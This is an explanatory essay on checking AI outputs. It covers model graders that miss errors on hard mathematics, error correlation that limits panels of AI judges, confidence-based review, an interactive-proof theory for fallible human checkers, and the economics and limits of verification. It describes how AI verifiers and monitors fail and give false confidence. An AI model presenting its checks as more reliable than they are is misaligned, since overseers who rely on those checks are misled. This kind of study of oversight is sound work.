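Developers increasingly use another model to check AI outputs. A critic reads a whole answer and describes its errors, while a step grader scores each step of the reasoning. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent over 500 hours marking errors in AI solutions to recent, difficult mathematics problems. A step grader that had scored 78.3 on an older test of finding errors scored 37.3 on this one, so a checker's error rate on easier work is a poor guide to its error rate on harder work.

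Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had 20 models grade them from 0 to 7. Two human experts gave the same grade 58 per cent of the time and were within one point 85 per cent of the time. No model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that its model judge tended to reject research-level proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

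A verifier that is useful on one task can be worthless on another. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports how often a verifier accepted another model's first answer unchanged after questioning that model. The first two rows show Claude Haiku 4.5 checking Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the last shows Gemini 3.1 Pro checking GPT-5.5.

| Verifier and questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
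|---|---|---|
| Haiku, graduate-level science | 67% | 15% |
| Haiku, Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
| Gemini, Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, answers that Haiku approved were slightly more likely to be wrong than answers it rejected. Newer models will probably do better on these questions, but people will also give them harder work to check.

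Checking every step can make accepted answers more reliable, but it can also mean declining most questions. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which one small open model rewrites an answer as a chain of justified steps and other models judge each step. On science questions, 56 per cent of the first answers were right, compared with 88 per cent of those the system certified, but it certified only 35 per cent of attempts. Generating eight answers and accepting one only when enough of them agreed used about as many output tokens and did about as well, with 83 per cent right when the same share was accepted.

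A refusal from this system was weak evidence that the answer was wrong. In one diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the rewriting had failed. Acceptance didn't guarantee a good argument. An outside model rejected the reasoning for 25 of 105 certified answers that matched the answer key, though no person confirmed its objections.

### Errors that models share

A second verifier helps only to the extent that it fails on different answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two verifiers accept wrong answers at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a wrong answer with probability

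*f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Two copies will both accept a wrong answer 0.25 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and about 1.4 per cent of the time if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.25. When one answer in a hundred is right, 16 per cent of the answers a single copy accepts are right. Requiring both copies to accept raises that share to 78 per cent if their errors are independent, but only to 39 per cent if ρ is 0.25, assuming the same correlation when they reject right answers.

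Gorbett and colleagues measured such overlaps in 15 open models, partly with probes on their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share at least one error. This method misses cases where both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

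Adding more judges soon stops helping. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured *r* = 0.39 for nine models, which makes them worth 2.18. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

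*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so better models may not be more independent checkers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different, cheaper kind of automated judge made mistakes in the same places as language models.

### Using confidence to choose what to check

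People can't check everything, so they could concentrate on the answers the model is least confident about. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which answers to check.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people's answers could improve on a model's, with over 420 people and questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9 per cent right. Using people's answers where the model's confidence was low raised this to 69.3 per cent. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so always choosing the better answer could have added at most 8.9 points. The model's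 confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't be used to identify those questions.

Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions with the lowest confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. They improved by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, but this was not statistically significant.

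The participants weren't specialists, so a pharmacist checking a list of medicines should catch more of a model's mistakes. A better signal than the model's stated confidence, such as a probe, could also improve the choice of which answers to review. Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the confident answers to find out how often those are wrong.

### A proof system for fallible people

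*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also provides a theory, published in September 2026, of what a person can conclude from questioning a model when the person makes mistakes too. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it. One failed check rejects the claim, and enough passed checks accept it. The guarantees require three numbers, fixed in advance:

- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model answers
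- *c*, the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly
- *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and passes *n* checks with probability at most

(1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ.

A true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. Adding checks therefore protects against false claims but gives a true claim more chances to fail.

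In one example, a person checks a matrix product with Freivalds' test, for which *q* is one half. If *a* and *c* are both about 0.99, five tests accept a false product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a true one at least 91 per cent of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand is an exact check if done correctly, but a person who does it correctly 93.8 per cent of the time might accept up to 6.2 per cent of false products. These reliability figures are assumed.

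The theory also shows when questioning cannot work. An organiser who randomly checks a schedule with 100 requirements, and makes a mistake in one check out of ten, would need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 per cent. Requiring that many passes would leave practically no guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule.

The condition on *c* is the hardest to meet. It must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the model gives accurate answers in a confusing form, so a high average success rate isn't enough. Nobody has yet tested the theory on people. The paper proposes comparing three groups with the same total time: one reviews the whole claim at once, another makes small checks using a fixed set of evidence, and the third makes small checks and asks for evidence as needed. The method would be an advance if people making small checks accepted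 fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones.

### Checking as the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that once AI can do most measurable work at little cost, the value people get from AI will depend on how much of its work they can verify. It predicts that companies will release unchecked work because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm. It also predicts that human verifiers will become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors and AI is taking over junior tasks, while senior experts are turning their knowledge into training data for their replacements.

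The premise that human time limits checking is only partly right. A program checked the 17-million-line Riemann proof in about three minutes, and readers in the study by Irons and colleagues were 28 per cent faster with retrieved passages than with full articles, with no significant loss of accuracy. The premise is strongest for work without a precise specification, such as the hospital summary. Research on shared errors gives good support to the paper's warning that AI checkers create false confidence, though a panel equivalent to two independent judges is still better than a single judge.

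The evidence for a shortage of future experts is thinner. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that the paper cites a fall of around 16 per cent in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the argument, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work. The paper itself suggests that practice with AI simulations could train people faster.

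Whether companies skip checks depends on who pays for mistakes. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each error costs $1,000, a perfect check is worth up to $20 per answer. A company that bears only a tenth of the loss would pay no more than $2 for it. The shortage of checking is therefore partly due to liability law, which governments can change.

### Correct but not understood

Even a perfect verifier shows only that an answer is right. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

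Lean users certified the Riemann proof two months later, before anyone could have read it. A certified proof settles whether a theorem is true, but until mathematicians read it, they don't know which idea made the difference or where else that idea might work. Much of a famous problem's value lies in the methods people develop while trying to solve it.

This doesn't weaken the proof as a certificate, which is enough for many purposes. A hospital can rely on a proof that a drug pump never exceeds its limit, even if nobody there finds the argument illuminating. A correct proof can also be a starting point for understanding. A good test of that understanding would be whether mathematicians who had studied the proof could adapt its method, without the model's help, to a problem the proof doesn't cover.
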